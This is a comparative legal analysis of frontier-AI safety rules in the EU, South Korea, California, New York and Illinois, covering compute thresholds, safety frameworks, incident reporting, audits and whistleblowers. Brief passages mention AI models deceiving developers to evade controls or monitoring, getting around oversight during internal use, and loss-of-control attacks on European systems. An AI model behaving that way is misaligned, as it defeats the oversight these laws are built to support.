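Signing the Code does not prove compliance, and the Code's objectives state that even following it is not conclusive evidence that a company has met its duties. The 2026 amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, goes further. Its recital 41 (EUR-Lex text) describes codes as having "limited legal effect" and creating no presumption of conformity. However, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The Commission also promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty.

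In a dispute, a company that followed a harmonised standard would be presumed to comply, and the regulator would have to show that it had not. A company that signed the Code has a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, but the burden of proof stays with the company. Providers can rely on the Code only until a harmonised standard is published, which could take a long time, since the Commission had not requested one by October 2026. Going by the dates in the European Parliament briefing, the first standard for high-risk systems took about 41 months from request to publication. At that pace, a request made in December 2026 would produce a standard in the spring of 2030.

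The original Article 56, which Mishcon de Reya also reproduces, let the Commission formally approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. The Omnibus removed that power, which could have given the Code more force, because legislators reasoned that a text with so little legal effect did not need formal approval. They left the rest of Articles 51 to 56 unchanged, except for who assesses whether a code is adequate. The Commission can still write binding common rules if the AI Office finds the Code inadequate.

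The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) came out on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code. They explain which models and companies the chapter covers, when the open-source exemptions apply and how the Commission intends to enforce the rules, whereas the Code describes how to comply. Sorbonne Université's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a copy of the Commission's own notice, explains that the guidelines are not legally binding but reflect the Commission's interpretation and will guide its enforcement. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can give a final interpretation of the Act. The guidelines can also change quickly. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) found that the Commission's position had changed on several points between a working paper from earlier that year and the final text.

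A company that has not signed the Code still has every duty in the chapter. Article 55 requires it to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. The guidelines suggest a gap analysis comparing the company's measures with those in the Code. According to the guidelines, non-signatories can also expect more requests for information, because the AI Office will know less about what they are doing.

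The AI Office sent its first requests for information in August 2026. The lawyer Mätzler concludes from them, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, that the Office expects companies to sign the Code or comply with its three chapters in another way. Meta, which rejected the Code, is legally free to choose its own methods, but the Office will probably still judge them against the Code.

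### Easy to update, or easy to weaken?

The main argument for leaving the detail to a code is that experts can revise it as the technology changes. Changing an article of the Act requires a Commission proposal and the agreement of both the Parliament and the Council. Revising the Code requires none of these, and Article 56 instructs the AI Office to encourage reviews. Some of the Code's requirements also change without revision, because it defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research and practice, beyond what most providers accept as best practice. A test that was good enough in July 2025 may therefore fall short in December 2026.

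So far there is little evidence that the quick revision procedure has been used. The version on the Commission's page is still the one from July 2025, and the risks have changed a great deal since then. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, supported by researchers and two members of the European Parliament. The letter describes a "seismic shift" in systemic risk during 2026, citing models with dangerous cyberattack capabilities and AI systems that attacked European computer systems in loss-of-control incidents.

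The objection to a code is that experts can loosen it, as well as tighten it, without a vote. Companies lobbied over the drafts. The Disruptive Competition Project's *How to Finalise the GPAI Code*, a post on a technology industry blog, argued after the third draft that regulatory overreach could leave signatories at a disadvantage. At least one safeguard got weaker. The third draft had a separate commitment not to retaliate against workers who tell the authorities about systemic risks. The final Code lists this as one of seven examples, joined by "and/or", of what a healthy risk culture might look like. EU law on whistleblowers still applies, so the loss may be small for staff in Europe, but many frontier researchers work in California.

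The Code is also voluntary, which gives companies some power over its content. Companies can refuse to sign it, as Meta did, and each refusal makes the AI Office's work harder, so the Office has a reason to keep the terms acceptable.

Article 55 limits how far a revision could go. The Commission has to assess whether a code covers the legal duties and publish the result. So a code without incident reporting ought to fail, but one that allowed 30 days to report a death would probably pass. The Omnibus may have weakened this check slightly. The AI Office and the AI Board used to make the assessment together, but now the Commission makes it alone, after taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. The Commission also runs the AI Office, which organised the drafting and asks companies to sign.

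Companies' own frameworks are even easier to change. A signatory can redefine its risk tiers if it records and explains the change and sends the new version to the AI Office. The open letter similarly complains that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and it asks the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

The argument about updating is strongest for testing methods, which do go out of date. But Article 55 already requires state-of-the-art evaluation, and that requirement would remain even if the Code were weakened. The incident deadlines, the outside evaluators' access and the rule against proceeding with an unacceptable risk exist only in the Code. None of them depends much on the latest research, so legislators could have put them in the Act without making it obsolete.

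## What South Korea's AI Basic Act requires of frontier developers

South Korea's AI Basic Act is mainly a law for building an industry. Article 1, in CSET's translation, combines protecting human rights and dignity with strengthening national competitiveness. The Korea Legislation Research Institute's contents list shows 17 articles in the chapter on AI technology and industry, covering matters such as training data, start-ups, data centres and support for small businesses. Only six articles, 31 to 36, place duties on businesses, and Article 32 applies to frontier developers.

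*Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) describes the Act's mixture of promotion and regulation as a political choice. Officials at the Ministry of Science and ICT, which steered the bill, have implied informally that they mainly wanted a legal basis for promoting AI and included regulation to win over citizen groups and progressive lawmakers. Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, is not a neutral source, since he advised the ministry against copying the EU and later helped draft proposals to amend the Act. But his account fits the balance between promotion and regulation in the Act's articles.

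Park traces part of the inspiration for the frontier article to SB 1047, a frontier-only California bill vetoed about three months before South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024. The idea became law in South Korea as one short article of a broad act.

### High-impact AI and transparency

Article 31 requires businesses to tell users in advance that a product runs on generative or high-impact AI. They must also label generative AI output and make realistic fake audio, images and video clearly recognisable as such. Under Articles 33 to 35, a provider must check whether its product counts as high-impact. If it does, the provider needs a risk management plan, a way of explaining results, measures to protect users, human oversight and records. It must also "endeavor" to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights.

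The ministry cut these duties back when it wrote the detailed rules. Its guideline counts hiring software as high-impact only if the hiring is fully automated, so the CV sorter from the EU example would probably not count if a person made the final choice. The ministry also treats the company that buys such software as the "user" whom the Act protects, which leaves the job applicant with much less protection. Jie reported that when the Act took effect, the government held that no service in Korea yet counted as high-impact. The ministry left the frontier duties mostly unchanged, which Park attributes to the small number of developers they affect.

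### Article 32

Article 32 takes up about 115 words in Park's English text. It applies to "AI business operators", a term that covers companies that develop and provide AI as well as those that offer products using it. The ministry places this article's duties on developers. Once the computation used to train an AI system reaches a level set by presidential decree, the developer must:

- identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life cycle;
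- set up a risk management system that monitors and responds to AI-related safety accidents;
- submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT.

The article's last paragraph instructs the minister to publish the methods for doing all this.

Suppose a developer trains a model that turns out to be good at breaking into computer systems. The first duty would require the developer to look for such abilities during training, judge how much harm they could do, and reduce the risk, perhaps by training the model to refuse certain requests. The second would require it to watch for attacks after release and have a procedure for responding to them. The developer would then report on both to the ministry.

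The developer would have to work out nearly everything else for itself. Article 32 names no risks or tests and sets no level of risk at which a developer has to stop. It does not require the developer to get an outside evaluation, protect the model's weights against theft, or publish anything. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025) describes the duty to submit results as not strictly a transparency obligation to the end user.

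The Act does not define "safety" either. 김 and 홍 (2026), in *인공지능기본법상 안전 개념에 대한 법적 연구*, a Korean legal study of the concept, argue that this leaves the scope of the safety duties unclear. This is a serious gap for catastrophic risk because a developer could concentrate on common minor harms, do little about rare and enormous ones, and still reasonably claim to be following the article.

### The decree's three conditions

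The government issued the enforcement decree on 21 January 2026, one day before the Act took effect, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. Article 24 of the decree sets the computation threshold at 10^26 operations, the same as California's, and adds two conditions not found in Article 32 of the Act. The system must use state-of-the-art AI technology, and its risks must be able to broadly and significantly affect human life, physical safety or fundamental rights. Article 32 covers only systems that meet all three conditions.

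The extra conditions give developers room to argue that their models are not covered. A company whose model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train could claim that the model no longer used the most advanced technology once newer models had overtaken it. The condition on risk is also somewhat circular, because a company cannot tell whether its model poses a broad and significant risk until it has done some of the assessment that Article 32 requires only for covered systems.

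The decree is also broader than California's statute because it is not limited to general-purpose models. It could cover a large model trained only on biological data if the model met the conditions. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains that a system can fall under both the frontier and high-impact rules. A frontier model that runs part of the electricity grid might be one example.

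Some critics object to measuring computation at all. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from a Washington technology think tank, calls compute thresholds blunt and favors performance-based oversight. Park points out that much of recent models' ability comes from the computation they use while answering, which a training total leaves out. These are good reasons to expect the threshold to go out of date, but the government can change it by decree without returning to the National Assembly.

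### The guideline and the draft notice

On 22 January 2026 the ministry published a guideline on AI safety, which it had assigned the Korean AI Safety Institute to produce. Park calls the guideline's requirements rigorous, but also broad and ambiguous. The guideline is not binding, so binding detail has to come from the ministerial notice that Article 32 provides for. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a draft notice in the ministry's 2025 package, but the ministry was still consulting on a draft in August 2026. Article 32 therefore applied for at least seven months without binding instructions on how to comply.

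BSA's *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026) describes and criticises the August draft. BSA is a software industry association whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon Web Services. The draft defines an incident as a case in which a malfunction "or a similar cause" leads to actual harm to someone's life, body or fundamental rights, or to serious harm to public safety. The developer would have 24 hours to file a first report after learning of an incident. A report on its initial response would be due within 7 days of the first report. A final report would be due within 15 days of the first and would cover the cause, the scale of the harm and a plan to prevent a repeat.

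BSA objects that fundamental rights in the Korean constitution include privacy and the protection of honour, so companies could not easily separate reportable incidents from ordinary errors. It also warns that companies might assess fewer risks in order to have fewer incidents to report. The criticism is fair because many minor reports would make the dangerous incidents harder to spot. BSA's alternative, a list of severe harms such as death and major property damage, would better suit a rule on catastrophic risk. Its request that the reporting period start only once a company has confirmed an incident is less convincing, because a slow investigation would delay the warning.

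The draft may also be too narrow in a way BSA does not mention. A model that competently helps someone make a pathogen has not malfunctioned, so unless the ministry reads "similar cause" broadly, the developer might not have to report one of the worst things its model could do.

Under the draft, a developer counts all computation related to training, including data preparation and fine-tuning, but may leave out work that made no substantial contribution to the model's capabilities. A company that "substantially" modifies someone else's model, and so brings it within Article 32, takes on all of the duties. If a base model took 9 × 10^25 operations and a second company added another 10^25, the second company would have to assess risks from a training process it never saw, while the original developer would have no duties under Article 32. BSA wants to limit the second company's duties to the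 risks its own changes create. That would be fairer, but nobody would then have to assess the rest of the model.

Article 32 is about as long as the EU Act's list of safety duties, and most of the difference in depth comes from the supporting documents. The EU has a detailed Code of Practice, while South Korea had only a non-binding guideline and a draft notice by August 2026. South Korea's AI Safety Institute published a Korean guide to the EU Code that July (AISI, *EU 인공지능법 범용인공지능(GPAI) 실천강령(CoP) 한글 안내서 발간*, 2026). The Korean draft notice is stricter on incidents, with a 24-hour deadline that is shorter than any in the EU Code. It would also bind every covered developer, while the Code is voluntary.

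### Covered models in 2026

No Korean model had reached 10^26 operations when Park's article appeared in 2026. Park expected only a few American models to exceed that figure, and cited estimates by Epoch AI, a research group, of 3.8 × 10^26 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4. He calls these forecasts speculative. Even if they are right, both models would have to meet the decree's other two conditions. Neither Park nor BSA names a developer that has submitted results to the ministry.

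The frontier duties in 2026 therefore fell on foreign companies, if they fell on anyone. That suits a law meant to promote Korean industry, because domestic developers get the support without these duties. It could also make the ministry cautious. Park reports that the government has weighed American technology companies' views carefully because of the alliance with the United States, possible trade disputes and Korea's need for their technology. The US government is also following the law, and the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for exporters, advises companies to assess compliance before launch, especially if they offer generative, high-impact or large-scale advanced AI.

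### The grace period and the amendments

Companies had almost no time to prepare, because the final decree and guidelines came out within a day of the Act taking effect. A 2025 bill to delay the duties for three years had failed to win support in committee. The ministry instead announced a one-year grace period, which should end around 22 January 2027. Until then it will not impose fines. It will investigate only serious cases, such as loss of life or human rights abuses, so a developer that only fails to submit its results in 2026 faces little risk of enforcement.

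The National Assembly passed a substantial amendment in late December 2025, before the Act took effect. According to DLA Piper, the amendment enlarged the national AI committee, defined training data, created a legal basis for AI research institutes and strengthened protections for vulnerable groups in impact assessments. Some of these changes had to wait for an amended decree in July 2026. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), a Korean law firm's summary of the draft decree, lists priority for AI products in public procurement, help with the cost of AI services and investment in start-ups through a public venture fund. None of the listed measures concerns frontier safety, and BSA's August description of Article 32 still matches the original duties and the decree's three conditions.

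More changes are likely. In an action plan finalized in February 2026, a presidential council instructed the ministry to amend the Act. Park's summary of the planned amendments focuses on whom the Act protects, how developers and their customers share the duties, and transparency. In March the ministry set up a working group of experts from industry, universities and civil society. BSA, a participant, expects the group to consider whether training computation is still a suitable test for Article 32, whether the duties should apply to models or to systems, and who should bear them. It has asked the ministry to delay the binding notice until the group finishes, because companies might otherwise prepare for rules that soon change. A delay would spare them some wasted work, but it would leave frontier developers without binding instructions while officials settle problems that mostly concern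 other parts of the Act.

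## What the frontier-only statutes of California, New York and Illinois require

The statutes of California, New York and Illinois mostly require a frontier developer to publish how it manages the risks of its models and then to do what it has published, whereas the EU and Korean laws require it to reduce those risks. New York and Illinois took much of their wording from California's SB 53, so a description of SB 53 covers most of the other two. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three as a de facto national standard, because developers offer the same models nationwide.

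### Catastrophic risk in deaths and dollars

Nearly every safety duty in SB 53 depends on its definition of catastrophic risk, which sets thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. Under the full text in AGORA, deaths and serious injuries count together, so an incident that seriously injured 60 people and killed nobody would qualify. Lost share value does not count as lost property. If an unsupervised model attacked a bank, cost it $300 million in stolen money and repairs, and wiped $5 billion off its market value, the incident would fall below the $1 billion threshold.

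The risk must also be "foreseeable and material", and the statute does not specify how probable a risk must be to meet that test. Even so, a California developer knows which harms to look for, unlike a Korean developer reading Article 32. But harms outside the definition, such as the large-scale manipulation covered by the EU's Code of Practice, create no duties.

### California's safety framework

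A large frontier developer, meaning one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework". The framework has to describe how the company approaches ten topics, including:

- the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and how the company tests for them;
- the safeguards it applies, and how it reviews them before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company;
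- its use of outside parties to assess risks and safeguards;
- its protection of unreleased model weights against theft or tampering;
- the risks of its own internal use, including a model getting around the company's oversight.

The statute sets no minimum for any of these. A company could set its biology threshold so high that no model would reach it for years, and the framework would still cover the required topic. The framework has force mainly because the company must comply with it. No law requires a company to promise that it won't release a model above a certain threshold until two named safeguards work. But a company that makes this promise breaks California law if it releases the model anyway, which gives companies a reason to promise little.

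The legislature acknowledged in its findings that the major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily. Writing one is therefore little extra work for them, but the state can now fine a company for departing from its own framework.

A company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but the statute does not require it to publish before the change takes effect. A company could apparently relax a rule on 1 March, release a model under the looser rule on 2 March, and publish the change and its reasons at the end of the month. An EU signatory can loosen its framework too, but Article 55 would still require it to mitigate systemic risk, whereas California has no equivalent duty.

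SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. That makes the published documents more useful, since a company could be fined for describing a safeguard it did not have.

### Releases and internal use

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it makes a new or substantially modified frontier model available to others. The report must give basic facts such as the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses and any restrictions. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The system cards that companies already publish with new models can serve as the report.

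A smaller company that trains a frontier model therefore does not have to publish anything about catastrophic risk. Companies that must publish a report can do so at the same moment they release the model, so outsiders may have no time to read it before release.

California does not require a transparency report for a model that only the company's staff use, but a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. Only officials who need the information may see them, and the public cannot obtain them through a records request. While a model is used only inside the company, the summaries may be the only regular account of it that any California official receives.

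Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The statute does not require them to send that version to the state.

### Incidents

SB 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury;
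- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* directs companies to file reports with the California Cybersecurity Integration Center. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature a summary each year without company names.

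Only the deception clause in SB 53 covers an event that has not yet harmed anyone. If criminals stole the weights of a model that can help design pathogens but nobody had used it yet, the EU Code would require a report within five days, while SB 53 would require none. That is a serious weakness in a law against catastrophes, because a warning would be most useful between the theft and an attack. The deception clause is better designed for early warning, but the developer has to notice the deception and judge for itself how much it raises the risk.

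### Whistleblowers

SB 53 protects "covered employees", the staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for reporting, or use a contract to stop them from reporting, a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the report and must make it to one of the listed recipients, which are the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, and a covered colleague with power to investigate, but not journalists.

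These rules strongly protect the people they cover. An employee who sues has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues and can award legal fees. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal channel, give the person who reported monthly updates, and share reports each quarter with its directors and officers, except any whom the report accuses.

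Covered employees are a narrow group, however. An engineer who trains models may see a danger before the safety team does, but would not qualify unless managing such risks was part of the job. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report breaches of SB 53, but it may help less when an employee sees a danger that breaks no rule.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature repealed the first version of the RAISE Act before it took effect and replaced it with a text close to California's SB 53. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has almost identical definitions, framework topics (ten in all) and transparency report contents. The framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic, which may discourage the vaguest documents.

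New York's biggest change for a developer in an emergency is the shorter deadline for reporting a critical safety incident, which is 72 hours instead of California's 15 days. The period starts when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe one has. A company cannot delay the report by prolonging its investigation, as BSA's proposal for South Korea would have allowed. New York defines an incident the same way as California, though, so a theft of model weights that has hurt nobody still does not have to be reported.

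New York also requires registration. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three contact people. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or the information materially changes. It must also pay a share of the cost of administering the law. The penalty for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day, which is trivial for a company with over $500 million in revenue.

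This is the closest any of the three statutes comes to requiring a licence, because the ban covers even development. But the listed contents include nothing about safety, and the Act gives the regulator no grounds for rejecting a company.

New York's requirements could expand without new legislation. The Act creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services that can write rules. These may add reporting or publication duties, such as sending frameworks directly to the office or giving more information after an incident. The power seems to be about information and would be hard to read as permission to set a maximum level of risk. The office must also agree to any departure from the three-month schedule for internal-use summaries, whereas a company in California sets its own schedule.

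According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final law contains neither whistleblower protection nor the third-party audits in earlier drafts. The lack of whistleblower protection is the more important omission, and safety staff in New York will have to rely on general employment law. The Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, which is unlikely to exclude a widely used model. It exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

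### Illinois's yearly audit

Illinois's SB 315 repeats most of these duties and adds an independent audit. According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, it is the first state law to require frontier developers to have one. The audits start on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later. The framework duty also starts in 2028, while registration and whistleblower protection apply from January 2027.

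The company chooses and pays its auditor. The Illinois General Assembly text requires the auditor to have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The Act does not specify whether regular consulting work for the same company would count as a financial interest.

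No state body approves auditors, so the company is the first to judge whether an auditor is competent. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Latham & Watkins expects few qualified candidates at first, because financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety and safety researchers may lack auditing experience.

The audit checks the company's compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which covers the framework, the transparency reports, the internal-use summaries and the ban on misleading statements. Latham & Watkins describes it as a check on compliance with the whole Act, but incident reporting, registration and whistleblower protection are in other sections. An auditor would not have to check whether the company had failed to report an incident, unless the framework itself made a commitment about incident reporting.

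Suppose a framework commits a company to testing each new model's ability to help with biological weapons at set points during training, and to having a named executive approve the results before release. The auditor could ask for the test records, check their dates against the training schedule, and find out whether the executive had the authority to stop a release. The auditor's report would state whether the company had substantially complied, describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, recommend improvements, and assess the company's internal controls. The Act does not require the auditor to judge whether the tests were good enough or the threshold sensible.

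The Act gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary, including the unredacted versions of published documents. The company can require the auditor to read them on the company's premises and take no copies or notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. It sends the same redacted copy to the state emergency management agency and the attorney general. Both can ask for access to the report, but the Act allows redactions in that version too, so they may not see everything the auditor found.

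Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a move beyond relying on what developers report about themselves. That is fair in that an audit can catch a company that ignores its own rules, which California and New York would discover mainly from a whistleblower or an accident. But an audit does little about a company whose rules are weak.

Several smaller provisions also differ from those of the other two states:

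- A developer reports an incident within 72 hours, as in New York, but to both the agency and the attorney general.
- It renews its disclosure statement every year.
- The risk summaries in its transparency reports have to be machine-readable.
- Employees have protections similar to California's on paper, but the Act's list of punishable violations omits retaliation and the Act gives nobody a right to sue. A dismissed researcher would need the state's general Whistleblower Act.

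Illinois also goes further in letting developers follow federal rules instead of its own. California and New York may let a developer follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reports. In Illinois, a developer could follow an equivalent federal regime instead of the whole Act, if that regime also required independent audits.

### What none of the three requires

No official in California, New York or Illinois has to approve a frontier model before its release, and none of the statutes authorizes blocking or recalling one. President Trump's June 2026 executive order set up a federal process for reviewing new frontier models, but Latham & Watkins describes the process as voluntary.

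The statutes also do not prohibit releasing a model that its developer considers dangerous. They impose no duty of reasonable care like the one in the vetoed SB 1047, and they do not specify which tests a company must run or which attackers its security must withstand. Americans for Responsible Innovation complains that no law requires adequate safety practices, which is true of these three states but not of the EU. The California and New York legislatures said that they were aiming for transparency and that safety would depend partly on developers taking due care.

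Unlike the EU's rules, the three statutes also do not require early notice of a new model, which can come while the model is still in training. New York and Illinois will know which companies develop frontier models, but their registration rules do not require a company to announce a new model.

A company's own framework can partly fill these gaps, because a promise in it to stop at a certain level of risk becomes enforceable. How much the statutes require in practice therefore depends on documents that the companies write and can change.

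### Other states, and California's SB 813

In July 2026, when most state legislatures had finished for the year, Levi and colleagues counted Illinois as the third state with a frontier-only statute. Connecticut's 2026 Act covers frontier developers only through its rules on whistleblowers and internal reporting. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) lists California, Connecticut and Virginia as states with a framework for independent AI auditing. Those laws concern the auditors and are not themselves frontier statutes.

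California's version is SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must set up a system by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency will write the criteria for expertise and independence, and procedures for suspending an organisation that misrepresents its work or has a conflict of interest. It must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

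SB 813 places no new duty on frontier developers. It states that nobody has to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit to develop or operate AI in California. A developer might still choose an audit because a court could treat it as relevant but not conclusive evidence if someone later sued over harm from the model.

A companion law, AB 1405, requires a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). From that date, it bars unregistered people from certain audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. California will therefore screen auditors without requiring frontier developers to use them, while Illinois requires audits but leaves developers to screen the auditors. If California later added an audit requirement to SB 53, it would already have a way to check auditors' qualifications.

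### The duties side by side

In the EU column, "Act" marks a binding duty and "Code" marks a term of the voluntary Code of Practice.

| Duty | EU, models with systemic risk | South Korea, Article 32 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the risk | Yes (Act) | Yes | Only as the company's framework provides | As in California | As in California, from 2028 |
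| Safety framework | Full copy to the AI Office; public summary only where necessary (Code) | Risk management system, with no duty to publish | Published in full, apart from redactions | As in California, but "in detail" | As in California, from 2028 |
| Report on each new model | Model Report to the AI Office (Code) | Results to the minister | Published by the time of release | Published by the time of release | Published by the time of release; machine-readable summaries |
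| First report of an incident | "Without undue delay" (Act); 2 to 15 days (Code) | Must respond to accidents; draft notice would require a report in 24 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
| Internal use | Assess risks from development and use (Act) | Manage risks throughout the life cycle | Risk summaries to the state, normally every three months | As in California | As in California |
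| Security of model weights | Adequate protection (Act); company names the attackers it must withstand (Code) | Not specified | Company describes its practices | As in California | As in California, from 2028 |
| Outside checks | Independent evaluators get access after release (Code) | None | Company describes its use of third parties | As in California | Yearly compliance audit from 2028 |
| Whistleblowers | Non-retaliation is only an example of good practice (Code); separate EU law applies | None | Protected, with a right to sue | None | Protected, but with no fine or right to sue under the Act |
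| Notification or registration | Notify the Commission within two weeks of a model qualifying (Act) | None beyond submitting results | None | Disclosure statement every two years | Disclosure statement every year |
| Government approval before release | No | No | No | No | No |

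## Which developers are covered: compute and revenue thresholds

The EU, South Korea and the US states all start from the total computation used to train a model, but they set different thresholds and attach different conditions.

| Law and category | Training computation | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| EU, any general-purpose model | More than 10^23 operations, as a rough guide | Generates language, or images or video from text |
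| EU, model with systemic risk | More than 10^25, as a presumption | None; the Commission can also designate models below the figure |
| South Korea, Article 32 | 10^26 | State-of-the-art technology; broad and significant risk |
| California, New York, Illinois and Connecticut, frontier developer | More than 10^26 | None |
| The same four states, large frontier developer | More than 10^26 | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including affiliates |

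The EU's 10^25 figure is only a presumption, and the Commission can also designate models below it. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including a model's size, training data, benchmark results and reach. The Annex presumes a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. The Commission could therefore place a model trained with less compute in the strictest class if many businesses depend on it.

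No official in the four states has a similar power. A model that took 9.9 × 10^25 operations to train falls outside their frontier rules, however dangerous it is.

The revenue limit is meant to spare smaller companies. Most of the requirements in California's SB 53 apply only to developers that exceed both the compute and revenue limits (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Legislators raised the revenue limit from $100 million to $500 million while the bill was in progress, one of several changes made to satisfy opponents (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025).

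### Counting later training

Developers usually train a model in stages. A long first run, called pretraining, teaches it to predict text, and reinforcement learning then improves it at tasks such as coding. Training of the same model may continue over several releases. California counts the computing operations from all these stages toward its threshold of 10^26. If pretraining took 5 × 10^25 operations and reinforcement learning took 3 × 10^25, the first release would be below the threshold. A second release trained with another 3 × 10^25 operations would bring the total to 1.1 × 10^26 and count as a frontier model.

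The EU counts compute a little more broadly. Recital 111 of the Act includes compute used for anything meant to improve a model before release, such as generating synthetic data (training material written by another model). California's definition does not mention synthetic data. South Korea's draft notice would include data preparation.

The laws differ more when one company builds on another's model. Suppose training the original model took 9 × 10^25 operations and a second company uses another 2 × 10^25 to modify it. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, the second company normally becomes a provider only if its own work used more than a third of the original computation. Here it used less than a quarter, so the safety duties would stay with the original developer. South Korea's draft would instead give the second company all the duties.

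California's law might not impose duties on either company when one trains a model, another trains it further, and only the combined computing power exceeds 10^26 operations. The definition reproduced by the California Department of Technology describes a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power, and neither company did so alone. A court could read the clause differently, since it refers back to a definition that counts the original run. The uncertainty matters most for models whose weights anyone can download and train further.

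### Three invented developers

Three hypothetical companies all sell their models in the EU, South Korea and California. Oakhurst has $40 billion in annual revenue, and its latest model took 6 × 10^26 operations to train. Pellin is a start-up that has raised $4 billion from investors but had only $200 million in revenue last year, and its model took 2 × 10^26 operations. Varga is an online retailer with $30 billion in revenue. Its researchers are unusually efficient, so their model took only 4 × 10^25 operations but has as much knowledge of dangerous pathogens as Oakhurst's.

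Oakhurst is over every threshold. It has the EU's safety duties and, if its model meets the other two Korean conditions, the duties in Korea's Article 32. California classifies it as a large frontier developer, so it has to publish and follow a safety framework.

Pellin has the same duties as Oakhurst in the EU and South Korea, because neither uses a revenue limit. In California it is a frontier developer but not a large one, so it must publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents, but it needs no safety framework. The $4 billion from its investors does not count as revenue. Under the earlier $100 million limit, Pellin would have counted as large. It will become large if its annual revenue passes $500 million, or if a much richer company takes control of it, because California counts affiliates' revenue.

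Varga must notify the Commission, though it can argue that its model does not belong in the systemic-risk class. It has no frontier duties in South Korea or California, even though its revenue is 60 times California's revenue threshold. If it began further training that would bring its own total above 10^26 operations, it would become a large frontier developer as soon as that training started.

California's statute therefore requires more of the start-up than of the retailer, even though the retailer has an equally dangerous model and could more easily afford the paperwork. Whether this is a serious fault depends on how many real companies resemble Varga.

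### Claude models below the limit

In 2025, only a few models seemed to exceed 10^26 operations, according to outside estimates reported in the Carnegie Endowment's analysis, and legislators could reasonably expect the strongest future models to exceed that threshold too. But on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan credits algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods that get more capability from the same computation.

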